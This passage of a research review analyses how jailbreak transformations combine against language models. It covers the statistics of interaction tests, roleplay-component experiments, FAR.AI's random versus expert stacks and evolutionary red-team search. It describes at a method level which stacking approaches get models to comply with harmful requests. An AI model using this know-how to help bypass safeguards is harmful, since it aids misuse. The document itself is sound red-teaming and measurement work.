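In the example, the sum in square brackets is 0.664. With 100 requests per cell, the standard error is 8.1 points, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the interaction runs from −17 to +15 points. So the tester can't tell whether A and B interfere strongly, reinforce each other or do neither.

Using another rule doesn't help much. The log-odds prediction is 23 points too high, but even this gap isn't statistically significant with 100 requests per cell, mainly because only about five of the plain requests succeed. Of the four verdicts, a significance test would support only the one that the stack beats B alone, and only barely.

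To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an interaction of size d at the usual 5 percent significance level, the tester needs about (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.664 / d² requests per cell:

| True interaction | Requests per cell | Prompts in four cells |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 130 | 520 |
| 10 points | 520 | 2,080 |
| 5 points | 2,080 | 8,300 |
| 2 points | 13,000 | 52,000 |

Estimating a main effect takes far fewer observations than estimating an interaction. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, explains that the standard error of an interaction is twice that of a main effect. If the interaction is also half as large, which the post describes as a reasonable default, detecting it takes 4² = 16 times as many observations. An experiment with an 80 percent chance of detecting the main effect then has only a 10 percent chance of detecting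 the interaction. If the interaction is as large as the main effect, detecting it takes 4 times as many observations.

A small test also overestimates the interactions it detects. With 100 requests per cell, only estimates of at least 16 points in either direction are statistically significant. If the true interaction is 10 points, the test has about a 23 percent chance of detecting it, and the significant estimates average about 21 points, twice the true value.

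Three-way interactions take even more requests to estimate, because each estimate combines eight measured rates. For the rates in the eight-cell table, the estimate has a standard error of 12 points with 100 requests per cell. Detecting a 10-point three-way interaction would take about 1,140 requests per cell, or more than 9,000 in total.

### Reusing the same requests

These figures assume that every cell has different requests. Four cells of 520 would need 2,080 requests, but FAR.AI's whole set has only 360. Testers usually run the same requests in every cell, so they can calculate the interaction for each request as its result with both transformations, minus its result with A alone, minus its result with B alone, plus its result with neither. The standard error of the average interaction is the standard deviation of these values divided by the square root of the number of requests.

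Reusing the same requests in every cell often makes the estimate more precise, because a request that is easy in every cell no longer adds much noise. Suppose half of the requests always fail, and the other half succeed at 10, 40, 60 and 88 percent in the four cells, twice the average rates. With 100 requests, reuse lowers the standard error from 8.1 to 5.8 points, and detecting a 10-point interaction takes about 265 requests per cell instead of 520. Reuse can also make the estimate less precise if A and B succeed on the same requests but the stack succeeds on different ones, because the values for individual requests then vary more.

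Running each prompt several times helps as well, but only up to a point. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates *prediction noise*, which comes from a model's varying answers to the same question, from *data noise*, which comes from the choice of questions. Repeated answers reduce only the prediction noise. If m is the number of answers per request in each cell, the variance of the estimated interaction is

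(data variance + prediction variance / m) / n

In the example with easy and impossible requests, the interaction is almost the same for every request, so nearly all the noise is prediction noise. Ten answers per prompt would reduce the standard error from 5.8 to 1.8 points. But if the true interaction varied between requests with a standard deviation of 30 points, getting the standard error below 3 points would take more than 100 requests, however many answers were sampled per prompt.

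Wang found that prediction noise was usually the larger of the two when models were compared on the same questions. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 questions, comparing two typical models question by question reduced the smallest detectable difference from 11 to 8 points, and averaging repeated answers reduced it further, to 2–4 points. Transformations may not behave the same way, because a transformation may change which requests are easy.

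*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a common mistake in using sample-size calculators to plan such a test, which is to apply the correction for shared questions to the variance of one model's score instead of the variance of the difference. In the paper's example, the required sample is about 1,028, and the mistake gives half that number. Calculating the interaction for each request in a small pilot avoids the mistake.

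Closely related requests are another problem because they provide less information than the same number of independent ones. In simulations from *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026), accounting for groups of related questions made the standard error of a model's score 1.4 to 2.1 times as large.

### Why the best pair looks better than it is

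A tester who measures all 132 ordered pairs will naturally look at the one with the largest synergy. That pair probably has some real synergy, if any exists, but it probably also had good luck. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the luck in a similar problem, where a language model proposes changes to its own instructions and keeps the one with the best score. The best of K noisy estimates overstates its true value by, on average,

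(1 − h²) × σ × κ

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured values, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. For K = 4, κ is about 1.03. For 132 it is about 2.6.

If none of the 132 pairs interacts, h² is zero, but with a standard error of 8 points the best pair would still show a synergy of roughly 20 points. If the true interactions also have a standard deviation of 8 points, half the variance is real. The best pair's measured synergy will then be about 29 points above the average, and about half of that will be measurement error. These figures are approximate because the pairs share the cells for single transformations, so their errors are correlated.

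Hu and Tang measured the effect in experiments where small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions over many rounds. When the models chose between versions using 16 test items, the final score on those items was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on new ones. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

If none of the 132 pairs interacts, testing each for significance at the 5 percent level will still produce about 6.6 false alarms on average, half of them apparent synergies. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models and compared every pair. Even with only six comparisons, 19 percent of the simulations gave at least one false alarm. A *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, reduced this to 4 percent. For 132 pairs the corrected level is 0.04 percent, and detecting a 10-point interaction would take about 1,280 independent requests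 per cell instead of 520.

The better-single rule is especially prone to false alarms if the tester counts every stack whose measured rate is higher than both parts. Suppose a stack is only as good as its better part. If all three true rates are equal, the stack has about a one-in-three chance of having the highest measured rate. If one part is much weaker than the other, the chance is about one in two. About 44 to 66 of 132 such pairs would therefore look synergistic by chance.

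The simplest remedy is to choose the best pairs on one set of requests and measure them again on another. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, adapted this to prompt searches by splitting the evaluation items many times, using one part of each split to weight the candidates and the other to score them, and averaging the results. For an interaction, the tester has to remeasure all four cells. A pair can look synergistic because A and B happened to do badly on their own, and comparing a new result for the stack with the old results for its parts would keep that error. New requests remove the bias, but the estimates remain noisy. When Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions on 64 unused items, the estimated gain was right on average, but single estimates were off by about 6 points.

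Statisticians can also correct the winner's estimate without new data. *Valuing Winners* (2026) describes a method by Andrews and colleagues that calculates the confidence interval given that this candidate came first. When the leading candidates are close together, the interval can become infinitely wide. Andrews and colleagues therefore combine it with a more conservative interval that holds for all candidates at once, which limits the width.

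## Experiments on how transformations interact

Few published experiments compare a stack of transformations with its own parts. Bugnot and colleagues did this for every ordered pair of 12 transformations and found that stacking seldom helped the attacker. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, made the same comparison for three components of a roleplay prompt and found that every combination was, on average, much more effective than its parts. Much of the difference in results probably comes from how the two teams built their stacks.

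### Every ordered pair of twelve transformations

Bugnot and colleagues sent 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used collection, to DeepSeek's chat model, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. They chose these older models because stricter safeguards might have blocked all the weaker transformations and left nothing to compare. A language model applied each transformation by rewriting the request. For a pair, it applied the first transformation to the request and the second to the result.

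Most of the transformations did little alone. One narrative framing was far stronger than the rest:

| Target model | Average of all 12 | Strongest transformation | Average of the other 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek chat | 11.9% | 63.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14.8% | 69.9% | 9.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 7.0% | 46.6% | 3.4% |

The persistence check showed that when the first transformation altered individual characters, most pairs produced no prompts in which both transformations were still present. Arguments in ordinary language survived much better, and one of them persisted alongside its partner in about 420 of 520 prompts on average. Persistence didn't guarantee success, since one group of pairs kept both transformations in 338 prompts on average but succeeded on only 0.76 percent of them.

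The researchers then dropped every pair whose count of persistent prompts fell below the median for that model, which was 134 for DeepSeek. This left about 66 pairs per model. A pair passed the final test if it succeeded more often than each of its two transformations did alone. Depending on the model, roughly 7 to 18 pairs passed, which is 5 to 14 percent of all 132 pairs and about 10 to 28 percent of those that remained after the filter. The lower percentages count as failures both the pairs that erased one of their own transformations and the pairs that kept both but did no better than the stronger one alone.

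Whether stacking the narrative framing with another transformation appears to help depends on which of the two the stack is compared with. Adding the framing after a weaker transformation raised the success rate well above the weaker one's. But these stacks consistently did worse than the framing alone, and putting the framing first lowered the rate further. The paper's discussion lists the framing among the sources of synergistic gains, which doesn't fit its own comparison with both parts. If both transformations help on their own, a stack that does worse than the better one counts as interference under all four no-interaction rules from the previous section.

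No pair of transformations beat both of its individual transformations on all three models. Bugnot and colleagues conclude that the gains depend on how each developer trained its model. They may be right, but chance could produce the same result. If the successes fell at random among the same 66 pairs on each model, the expected number of pairs that succeed on all three would be at most about 0.5. The finding is evidence against a large set of pairs that works on every model, but it can't show that each model has distinctive weaknesses.

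### Problems with the comparison

The success rate of a pair covers only the requests on which both transformations persisted, while the rate of a single transformation covers all 520. The two sets may contain different kinds of request. Suppose transformation A succeeds on 20 percent of all requests but on 40 percent of the 134 where A and B both persist. If the pair succeeds on 30 percent of those 134, it would seem to beat A, even though A alone did better on the same requests. The bias can also favor the single transformation. Comparing all the rates on the same requests would remove it.

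Leaving out the other requests also makes a stack look more useful to an attacker than it is. A 30 percent success rate on 134 requests is 40 harmful answers, which is only 8 percent of all 520 requests if the stack fails on the rest.

The rates are noisy too, and the paper reports no significance tests. A measured rate of 12 percent on 134 prompts has a margin of error of about 5.5 points. By the previous section's calculation, between a third and a half of pairs that are exactly as good as their better part would pass this test by luck. Only 10 to 28 percent passed, so many pairs were probably worse than their better part. The same calculation makes any particular success hard to trust. According to the paper, some gains were substantial, but only a repeat on new requests could show which are real.

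Bugnot and colleagues also didn't compare the pairs with an additive prediction. Two of their transformations succeeded 16 and 13 percent of the time on DeepSeek. If plain requests almost never succeed, adding the percentages predicts 29 percent for the pair, and treating the two as independent chances predicts 27 percent. A pair that succeeded 20 percent of the time would count as synergistic in this study but as interference under either rule. The 5 to 14 percent is therefore not an estimate of the share of pairs that beat an additive prediction.

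The experiment combines at most two transformations, so it can't show whether adding a third would make a failed pair succeed or a successful pair fail. The researchers describe their results as a lower bound on the threat, since their simulated attacker never adapts a stack to the model's answers. The age of the models is a bigger limitation. A newer model may refuse prompts that worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it may also interpret prompts that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not, so it is unclear whether the attacks would succeed more or less often.

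### Three components in all eight combinations

Chowdhury and colleagues split a roleplay prompt into a persona, a scenario built around the request, and closing instructions about the task and the form of the answer. They tested all eight combinations of these parts, from the plain request to the full prompt, using four versions of the text. They ran the tests on four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. With 457 requests from AdvBench and another collection, HarmBench, the tests produced 58,496 answers.

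Each component had its own place in the prompt and kept the same wording and relative position in every combination, so no component could erase another. A judge sorted the answers into refusals, harmful compliance and "other", which included safe discussion and answers with too little content to be useful.

The paper gives the full set of rates for three of the models. With the components labelled A, B and C in no particular order, the average rates of harmful compliance were:

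| Components | Without C | With C |
|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 13.9% | 17.7% |
| A | 19.3% | 50.5% |
| B | 26.4% | 50.9% |
| A and B | 65.8% | 80.2% |

Each component alone raised the rate by 4 to 13 points. Without C, adding A and B together raised it by 52 points, far more than the 18-point sum of their separate effects. With C present, adding either A or B raised the rate by about 33 points, and adding both raised it by 62.5, slightly less than the sum of their separate effects.

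Across all four models, the interaction between A and B was +35.0 points without C and −9.2 points with it, so the three-way interaction was −44 points. In the three-model averages, every pair's interaction also changed from positive to negative when the third transformation was added. The interaction between A and C was +27 points without B and −10 with it, and the interaction between B and C was +21 without A and −17 with it.

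The negative interaction depends on which no-interaction rule the tester uses. Applying the four rules to the three-model averages gives these gaps between the measured rate for A and B together and the predicted one:

| No-interaction rule | Prediction without C | Gap | Prediction with C | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding percentage points | 31.8% | +34 | 83.7% | −4 |
| Adding log-odds | 34.7% | +31 | 83.1% | −3 |
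| Independent chances | 31.0% | +35 | 70.5% | +10 |
| Better single component | 26.4% | +39 | 50.9% | +29 |

Without C, A and B are synergistic under every rule. With C, two rules give slight interference and two give synergy. These results are averages over models and requests that differ widely in difficulty, which can distort the predictions, especially the log-odds and independent-chances ones.

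Part of the reversal is also unavoidable, because a success rate can't exceed 100 percent. The separate effects and pairwise interactions in the three-model averages predict a rate of 118 percent for the full prompt, so the three-way interaction would have been −18 points even if every answer had been harmful. The measured interaction was −37.5 points, so the 100 percent limit accounts for about half of it. This can happen even if A, B and C don't interfere with each other, because once two of them have overcome most refusals, the third has less left to add.

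### How much the labels matter

The sampling error is small because the experiment was large, but the judge marked 9,302 of the 58,496 answers (16 percent) as uncertain, including 8,001 it had labelled harmful. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore calculated how much the measured interactions could change if the doubtful labels were wrong. They first let every "other" answer count as either harmful or harmless, then did the same for both these and the uncertain answers.

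| | A and B without C | A and B with C |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated interaction | +35.0 | −9.2 |
| 95% sampling interval | +32.9 to +37.0 | −11.4 to −6.9 |
| Bounds if "other" labels may change | +11.4 to +51.8 | −41.8 to +12.4 |
| Bounds if uncertain labels may change too | −10.2 to +64.4 | −76.3 to +53.5 |

If both kinds of label are in doubt, either interaction could have the opposite sign. These bounds are a worst case, not an estimate of the judge's error, because reaching them would require nearly every doubtful label to be wrong in the direction that moves the interaction furthest. The positive interaction is the more robust of the two because it stays positive under any change to the "other" labels alone.

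Judge errors can reverse the sign of an interaction measured in percentage points only if the error rates differ between the four cells. If the judge wrongly counts a share f of failures as successes and misses a share m of real successes in every cell, the measured interaction is (1 − f − m) times the true one. At the error rates of FAR.AI's judge (f = 2.3 percent, m = 23.6 percent), a true interaction of 35 points would appear as 26.

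Such differences are plausible because the components change the form of the answer. A model that plays a role may write a report or a simulation, and the judge must decide whether that text contains usable help. The judge saw the original request and the answer but not the roleplay text around them. Chowdhury and colleagues say they have no representative human audit of the labels. Having people label a few hundred uncertain answers from each combination would narrow the bounds considerably.

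A second experiment gives some evidence that the effect of component A depends on context. The researchers left the prompt unchanged and edited the model's internal activations at the point where its answer begins, shifting them towards their average on prompts without A. When C was absent, this reduced harmful compliance by 13 to 72 points, depending on the model. When C was present, it still reduced compliance by 68 points in one model, but by only 10 and 14 points in two others, and it barely changed compliance in the fourth. The edits also made some models refuse harmless requests, so they don't isolate a mechanism that responds only to harm.

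### Consequences for pairwise tests

A pairwise array includes A and B together in at least one test, but not necessarily both with and without C. For three on/off components, four tests are enough for pairwise coverage, and there are two ways to choose them: the plain request plus each pair of components, or each component alone plus all three together.

Averaged across the three models, the estimated effect of C is 11 points in the first array and 26 in the second, compared with 18.5 over all eight combinations. As in the earlier four-test example, the interaction between A and B distorts the estimate for C, lowering it in the first array and raising it in the second.

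Either array would still have exposed the models' weakness, because each contains a stack that succeeds more than half the time. In this experiment, pairwise coverage is enough to find a failure but not to explain it. Pairwise coverage could miss the failure if C blocked A and B entirely, as in the earlier masking examples.

The average interaction between A and B in a random sample also depends on how often the sample includes C. With the four-model figures, the average would be about +13 points if half of the stacks included C, and about +22 if only 30 percent did. Neither average would show the change of sign.

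### Average lift in FAR.AI's random sweep

Timm and colleagues tested far more building blocks on newer models, but they measured average effects. In the first stage, they ran each of the 1,000 random stacks on 40 requests per model, eight from each harm domain.

The report plots the marginal lift of ten blocks on an axis marked to 5 points in either direction. The expert red-teamer used five of these blocks much more often than random selection did, and all five had a positive lift. The expert left out the other five, which had negligible or negative lifts. In a separate comparison across harm domains and the weaker models, three techniques raised the success rate consistently, while three others had mixed effects.

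Average lift can hide interactions because it dilutes any effect that depends on a particular partner. For example, a block that adds 2 points to every stack has about the same average lift as one that adds 50 points with one of the 23 core strategies and nothing with the others. In the roleplay experiment, component C had an average effect of 18.5 points, but its effect ranged from 4 to 31 points depending on the other components.

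FAR.AI's random sweep is large enough to measure the interactions between some pairs of transformations. Any two augmentations divide the 1,000 stacks into four groups of about 250. If the stacks' success rates had a standard deviation of 15 points, the estimated interaction would have a standard error of about 1.9 points. There are 210 such pairs, so the largest estimate would reach about 5 points by chance alone and would need to be checked in a repeat experiment. The sweep has only two or three stacks for each pairing of a core strategy with a re-encoding, which is far too few to measure their interaction.

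Timm and colleagues write that jailbreaks often become more effective in combination, and their expert's stacks did succeed more often than random ones. That doesn't establish synergy, because an expert who picks blocks with positive lifts will build better stacks even if their effects only add up.

### Whether stacking makes answers less useful

A stack of transformations can get past a model's refusals and still produce a poor answer, because the model also has to decode the prompt or play a part. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, measured it for 28 attacks on five Claude models. By the paper's labels, 17 of the attacks combine at least two mechanisms, such as an encoding and a persona.

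The researchers applied the attacks to harmless multiple-choice questions with known answers from five biology and science benchmarks. They tried ten ways of asking for each answer and kept the best score, since a real attacker would look for the phrasing that works best. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1 percent of its normal accuracy across the attacks and benchmarks. The more capable Opus 4.6, with its reasoning set to maximum effort, lost 7.7 percent.

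Decoding ability seems to explain much of this difference. In an audit of answers from three models, attempts were much more likely to contain correct answers when decoding succeeded, and Opus 4.5 could read ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. The loss was also larger on questions that required more reasoning. It averaged 21.8 percent on GPQA Diamond, the benchmark where reasoning helped most, and 12.0 percent on the biology questions of WMDP, where it helped least. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, the mean loss was 40 percent, even with a version of Opus 4.6 trained to be helpful without refusing.

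Attacks that added more tokens tended to reduce accuracy more (rank correlation 0.69), and this held separately for attacks with and without ciphers. Zhu and colleagues use added tokens as a rough measure of complexity, which reflects both layers of strategies and the length of a single elaborate cipher. The correlation suggests that longer stacks produce worse answers, but it can't show whether two transformations together reduce accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects.

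These results affect how far the older experiments apply today. Interference should shrink as models improve where the target model can't understand the doubly transformed prompt, but it will remain where one transformation erases another before the prompt reaches the target. The evidence on decoding also supports the earlier concern that FAR.AI's limit of one re-encoding per stack may become outdated.

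An attack success rate can also fail to reflect the loss of quality. FAR.AI's judge checks whether an answer is relevant and detailed, but not whether it is accurate, so a stack that produces confident mistakes would count as a success. Zhu and colleagues measured quality on harmless questions and assumed that the losses carry over to harmful ones. Most of their attacks don't get past Anthropic's current filters, so a small loss of quality doesn't mean that an attack works.

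### Attacks tested one at a time

Older work on combined attacks mostly tested whether they succeed. Huang's *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions* (2024) showed that an attacker who tried many random sequences of text encodings could get harmful answers from leading models of the time.

In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) studied combinations of defences, such as a filter on the prompt followed by a filter on the answer. They first compared 19 attacks on six models, running each attack on its own. This provides baselines for single attacks but can't show how two attacks interact.

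As a baseline, Luo and Han also sent the plain requests as many times as the attacks they were compared with, and counted a request as broken if any try succeeded. On Vicuna, an older open model, plain requests succeeded 58 percent of the time with five tries and 98 percent with 80. On Claude Sonnet 4, the rate rose only from 5 to 9 percent. A tester who allows many tries per request could therefore find no synergy on a weak model just because every rate is close to 100 percent. The plain request, each transformation alone, and the two combined all need the same number of tries.

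A transformation can also make a prompt less effective than the plain request. Three well-known persona prompts succeeded on 0 to 1 percent of requests against GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 5 to 7 percent for plain requests with the same number of tries. Luo and Han think developers have trained newer models to resist these fixed personas. But in the roleplay experiment, a newly written persona raised the average success rate on small open models. The measured effect of personas may therefore depend on how familiar the wording is to the target model.

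### Why the results differ

The results of the two interaction experiments would differ even if both required a pair to beat each of its parts. In the three-model averages of Chowdhury and colleagues, all three pairs met this standard, and the full stack beat every pair. Only 5 to 14 percent of the pairs tested by Bugnot and colleagues met it.

The most likely reason is how the transformations were stacked. Bugnot and colleagues had a language model rewrite its own earlier rewrite, which could remove or garble the first transformation. Chowdhury and colleagues placed fixed pieces of text next to each other. They also wrote the three components to fit together in a coherent roleplay, whereas the 132 pairs include every combination, however badly matched. Components chosen to fit together are more likely to produce synergy than a random pair.

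The starting rates matter too. In the pair experiment, one transformation alone succeeded on 47 to 70 percent of requests, so the 22 pairs that included it had a high rate to beat. In the roleplay experiment, no component exceeded 26 percent alone, which left much more room for improvement. The experiments also used different models, judges and sets of requests. Measuring how much each difference contributed would require running both kinds of stack on the same models and requests.

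### The evidence for each kind of effect

The only well-measured example of synergy is A and B without C. The effect is large and appears under all four rules in the three-model averages, but it was measured with only one judge, four versions of one kind of prompt, and small open models. The successful pairs in the 132-pair experiment are weaker evidence, because nobody has repeated them on new requests or compared them with an additive prediction.

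The evidence for interference is broader, but it comes mostly from older models. Many of the 132 pairs lost one of their transformations, and the strongest transformation did worse when combined with others than alone. These results are good evidence that combining transformations carelessly often hurts the attacker. The negative interaction in the roleplay experiment adds little support, because its sign depends on the rule and the labels, and the ceiling on success rates pushes it downwards.

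Additive effects have the least support, mainly because these experiments weren't designed to establish them. Estimating the interaction to within 5 points takes about 1,000 independent requests in each of the four cells, given the rates from the worked example in the previous section. To support additivity, the estimate would also have to be close to zero. Until someone runs such a test, additivity remains an assumption made for convenience in planning.

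There is almost no evidence on how transformations interact against the best-defended models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol among its 1,500 stacks. When nearly every combination's success rate is close to zero, the measured interaction will be too, even if the transformations would reinforce each other against a weaker safeguard.

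## Covering arrays, random sampling and guided search compared

A tester who doesn't know how transformations interact can use a covering array or a random sample to choose all the stacks in advance. *Guided search* instead uses earlier results or expert knowledge to choose tests. In the most direct comparison so far, combinatorial and random tests found about the same number of failures. A guided search found roughly twice as many, but on most of the models the failures it found were less varied.

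### Four methods on one safety task

That comparison comes from *STELLAR*, a January 2026 paper by researchers at BMW and the Technical University of Munich. It describes each test by eight features, including the harm category, the persuasion technique, politeness, slang and deliberate errors such as missing words. A language model receives one value for each feature, plus five example prompts from the public dataset BeaverTails, and writes a harmful prompt to match. A second model judges the answer to that prompt.

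The paper compares four ways of choosing the features. Random search picks them at random, and a combinatorial method aims to cover every combination of any four features. A third method, ASTRAL, works through a fixed grid built from fewer features. The fourth is the paper's own evolutionary search, which works as follows:

1. It starts with 20 random combinations of features and runs a prompt for each.
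2. The judge scores each answer from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). Combinations with lower scores are more likely to become parents.
3. The algorithm swaps features between two parents. One might contribute its harm category and the other its level of slang. It also changes some features at random.
4. It runs the new combinations, removes prompts that closely resemble others, keeps the most promising ones and repeats the process for two hours.

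The algorithm needs the judge's graded score because a yes-or-no verdict would not show which of two failed attacks came closer to succeeding.

*ASTRAL* (Ugarte, Valle and colleagues, 2025) uses a grid of 14 harm categories, six writing styles and five persuasion techniques. This gives 420 combinations, or 1,260 tests with three prompts each. Because there are only three features, running every combination amounts to a covering array of strength 3. ASTRAL also supports pairwise selection, which would need 14 × 6 = 84 combinations.

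In the original evaluation, Ugarte and colleagues compared ASTRAL with 1,260 prompts drawn from BeaverTails. On five of seven models, at least two of ASTRAL's three versions found more than twice as many failures. This doesn't show that the grid of combinations helped, because ASTRAL also wrote new prompts, using examples that had already worked against GPT-3.5. On the open model Mistral, keeping the same grid but showing the prompt writer examples of each style and persuasion technique raised failures from 267 to 368. *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini* (2025) describes how outside testers later used ASTRAL on that model before its release.

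*STELLAR* provides the missing comparison with randomly chosen features. It tested six models, with six runs of about 1,000 prompts for each method. The evolutionary search found the most failures on every model. The share of its tests that produced an unsafe answer ranged from 27 percent on GPT-5-Chat to 80 percent on Mistral 7B, on average 2.2 times the rate of the next best method. ASTRAL beat both random and combinatorial tests on only two of the six models, and otherwise the three performed about equally.

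### Why combinatorial tests did no better than random ones

Combinatorial and random tests tied, which is roughly what one should expect. Suppose a test's chance of failure depends only on interactions among four or fewer features. In an orthogonal array of strength 4, where every four-way combination appears equally often, the average failure rate then equals the average over the whole test space. A uniform random sample has the same expected rate. The array includes every four-way combination, but those that cause failures appear no more often than the rest.

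Random samples of this size also leave few gaps. Four features with three levels each have 81 combinations, and 1,000 random tests have about a 1 in 250,000 chance of missing any particular one. Gaps become likely only when the features have many more levels.

### Variety of the failures

To measure variety, the researchers pooled the failing prompts from all four methods and grouped them by similarity. For each method, the table shows the share of groups that contain at least one of its failing prompts.

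| Target model | Random | Evolutionary | Four-way | ASTRAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 92% | 82% | 90% | 58% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 91% | 86% | 91% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V2 16B | 89% | 79% | 89% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89% | 79% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 93% | 91% | 78% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 96% | 98% | 96% | 93% |

In *STELLAR*'s table, random tests reached more groups than the evolutionary search on four of the six models, tied with it on GPT-4o and were only two points behind on GPT-5-Chat. They did so even though they found far fewer failures, and so had fewer chances to land in each group. These results are less favourable to the evolutionary search than the paper's statement that random and combinatorial tests "occasionally" matched it, mainly on weaker models.

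ASTRAL had the lowest score on every model, but this is weak evidence against grids in general. ASTRAL used a smaller set of features, without the added typing errors and filler words, so it could not produce some prompts that the other methods could. The groups also describe prompts rather than the weaknesses behind them, and two prompts on different topics can succeed for the same reason.

### Limits of the comparison

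The 2.2-fold advantage may overstate how much an evolutionary search would help with stacked transformations. The harm category was one of the features, and the generator wrote a new request for each test. The search could therefore find failures more often by moving towards requests the model readily answers, without finding better ways to phrase them. A fair test of transformations would give every method the same requests.

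The judge could also bias the results towards the guided method. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers during the search and later classified them as failures or not. Its F1 score, which combines the rates of missed failures and false alarms, was 0.79 out of 1 on 1,000 labelled examples. A search for low safety scores will also select for answers that the judge wrongly scores as unsafe, whereas random testing will not. Scoring the final answers with a different judge, or with people, would show how much this affects the results.

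The combinatorial baseline is hard to assess because the paper doesn't report how many tests the four-way array contained or whether each run completed it. The size of the test space is also unclear, because the paper lists 5,600 combinations, which isn't a multiple of 13, as the total should be with 13 harm categories and no forbidden combinations. If 5,600 is right, running every combination would take less than eight hours at the five seconds per test that the paper assumes elsewhere, so there would be little need to sample.

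A second task in the paper suggests that guided search doesn't always sacrifice variety. The researchers tested in-car assistants that recommend places to visit, using 13 features with about 11.7 million combinations. On average, tests from the evolutionary search exposed failures at 2.5 times the rate of the baselines, and they were at least as varied as random and combinatorial tests on every system.

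### An expert against a random sample

A person can guide the search instead of an algorithm. In FAR.AI's July 2026 tests, Timm and colleagues compared 1,000 random stacks with 500 that an experienced red-teamer had specified by hand. The table shows how many passed the 75 percent threshold for a universal jailbreak in at least one of the five harm domains.

| Target model | Random (of 1,000) | Expert (of 500) | Random share | Expert share |
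|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 6.3% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 1.8% | 46.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The raw counts understate the difference because the expert's pool was half the size. An expert stack was about 12 times as likely as a random one to be a universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Many of the expert's successful stacks also worked in three or more domains, while the successful random ones more often worked in only one.

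These ratios compare one expert with one way of drawing random stacks. Another red-teamer might do better or worse, and the one at FAR.AI didn't tailor the stacks to any model or domain. Part of the expert's advantage may come from avoiding overloaded prompts. The uniform draws contain 10 or 11 augmentations on average, so a random sample of shorter stacks might narrow the gap.

The counts are probably too low. At the judge's overall error rates, a stack that truly succeeded on every request would score about 76 percent, just above the threshold. One that succeeded on 95 percent would score about 73 percent and would not be counted. In biology, the judge missed a third of real successes, so a perfect stack would average only 67 percent.

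Neither method found a universal biology jailbreak on Grok 4.5. Judge errors may have contributed, but they can't have made finding one impossible, because the expert's stacks included ten on the earlier Grok 4.3. The judge may miss fewer successes when a stack produces especially clear answers.

### What the 0.93 correlation means

Timm and colleagues also asked whether the expert had found different weaknesses or exploited the same ones more effectively. They calculated average success rates for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in each of the five domains, once for random stacks and once for the expert's. This gives ten pairs of rates. The rank correlation between them is

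ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where n = 10 and d is the difference between a model-domain combination's rank under one method and its rank under the other. Identical rankings would give 1. The result was 0.93, so the combinations where random stacks did best were nearly always the ones where the expert did best.

The researchers conclude that the expert refined attacks on weaknesses that random search had already found. The correlation supports this for domains, but it doesn't show that both methods succeeded with the same transformations. If requests about one domain are easier to get answered, two unrelated sets of attacks would both do better there. Differences between the two models could also produce part of the correlation. With only ten points, an approximate 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.72 to 0.98, even if the points are treated as independent.

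Because of this correlation, developers can still use a random sample to find which domains need better safeguards, even though the sample greatly understates how often a skilled attacker would succeed in them.

### Counting similar stacks

The expert's 385 successful stacks on Grok 4.5 are not 385 separate weaknesses, because the red-teamer used the same favoured blocks throughout. When FAR.AI estimates the cost of an attack, it corrects for such similarity. It measures the overlap between two stacks as the number of blocks they share divided by the number that appear in either, ignoring blocks that every stack contains. For n equally successful stacks with an average overlap of r, the correction gives an effective number of

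n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

Ten stacks with no overlap count as ten. If each pair overlaps by half, the same ten count as only 1.8.

This number cannot exceed 1/r, so it is a poor count of distinct weaknesses in large samples. Two uniform random stacks share about a quarter of their blocks simply because each contains about half of the augmentations. The 63 random successes on Grok 4.5 would then count as fewer than four weaknesses, even if they worked for many different reasons. Removing blocks one at a time to test which ones each stack needs would be more informative.

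### Newer models

These results date from July 2026, when FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. The tests also covered Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and neither search found a universal jailbreak for either model.

In November 2026, Gray Swan reported results for Gemini 4 Neon, a newer Google model. The chance of a break in one attempt was 5.7 percent for chemical misuse and 6.2 percent for biological misuse. These figures can't be used to update the comparison between random and expert stacks, because Gray Swan uses different attacks and doesn't count universal jailbreaks.

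### How guided search trades yield for variety

Suppose stacks with one of FAR.AI's 23 core strategies succeed half the time, and all other stacks always fail. In 500 random tests, about 22 would use that strategy and 11 would succeed. A guided search could first try every strategy ten times, which takes 230 tests and would produce about five successes. Using the remaining 270 tests on the strategy that worked would produce about 135 more. The guided search would have about 13 times as many successes, but both methods would have found the same weakness.

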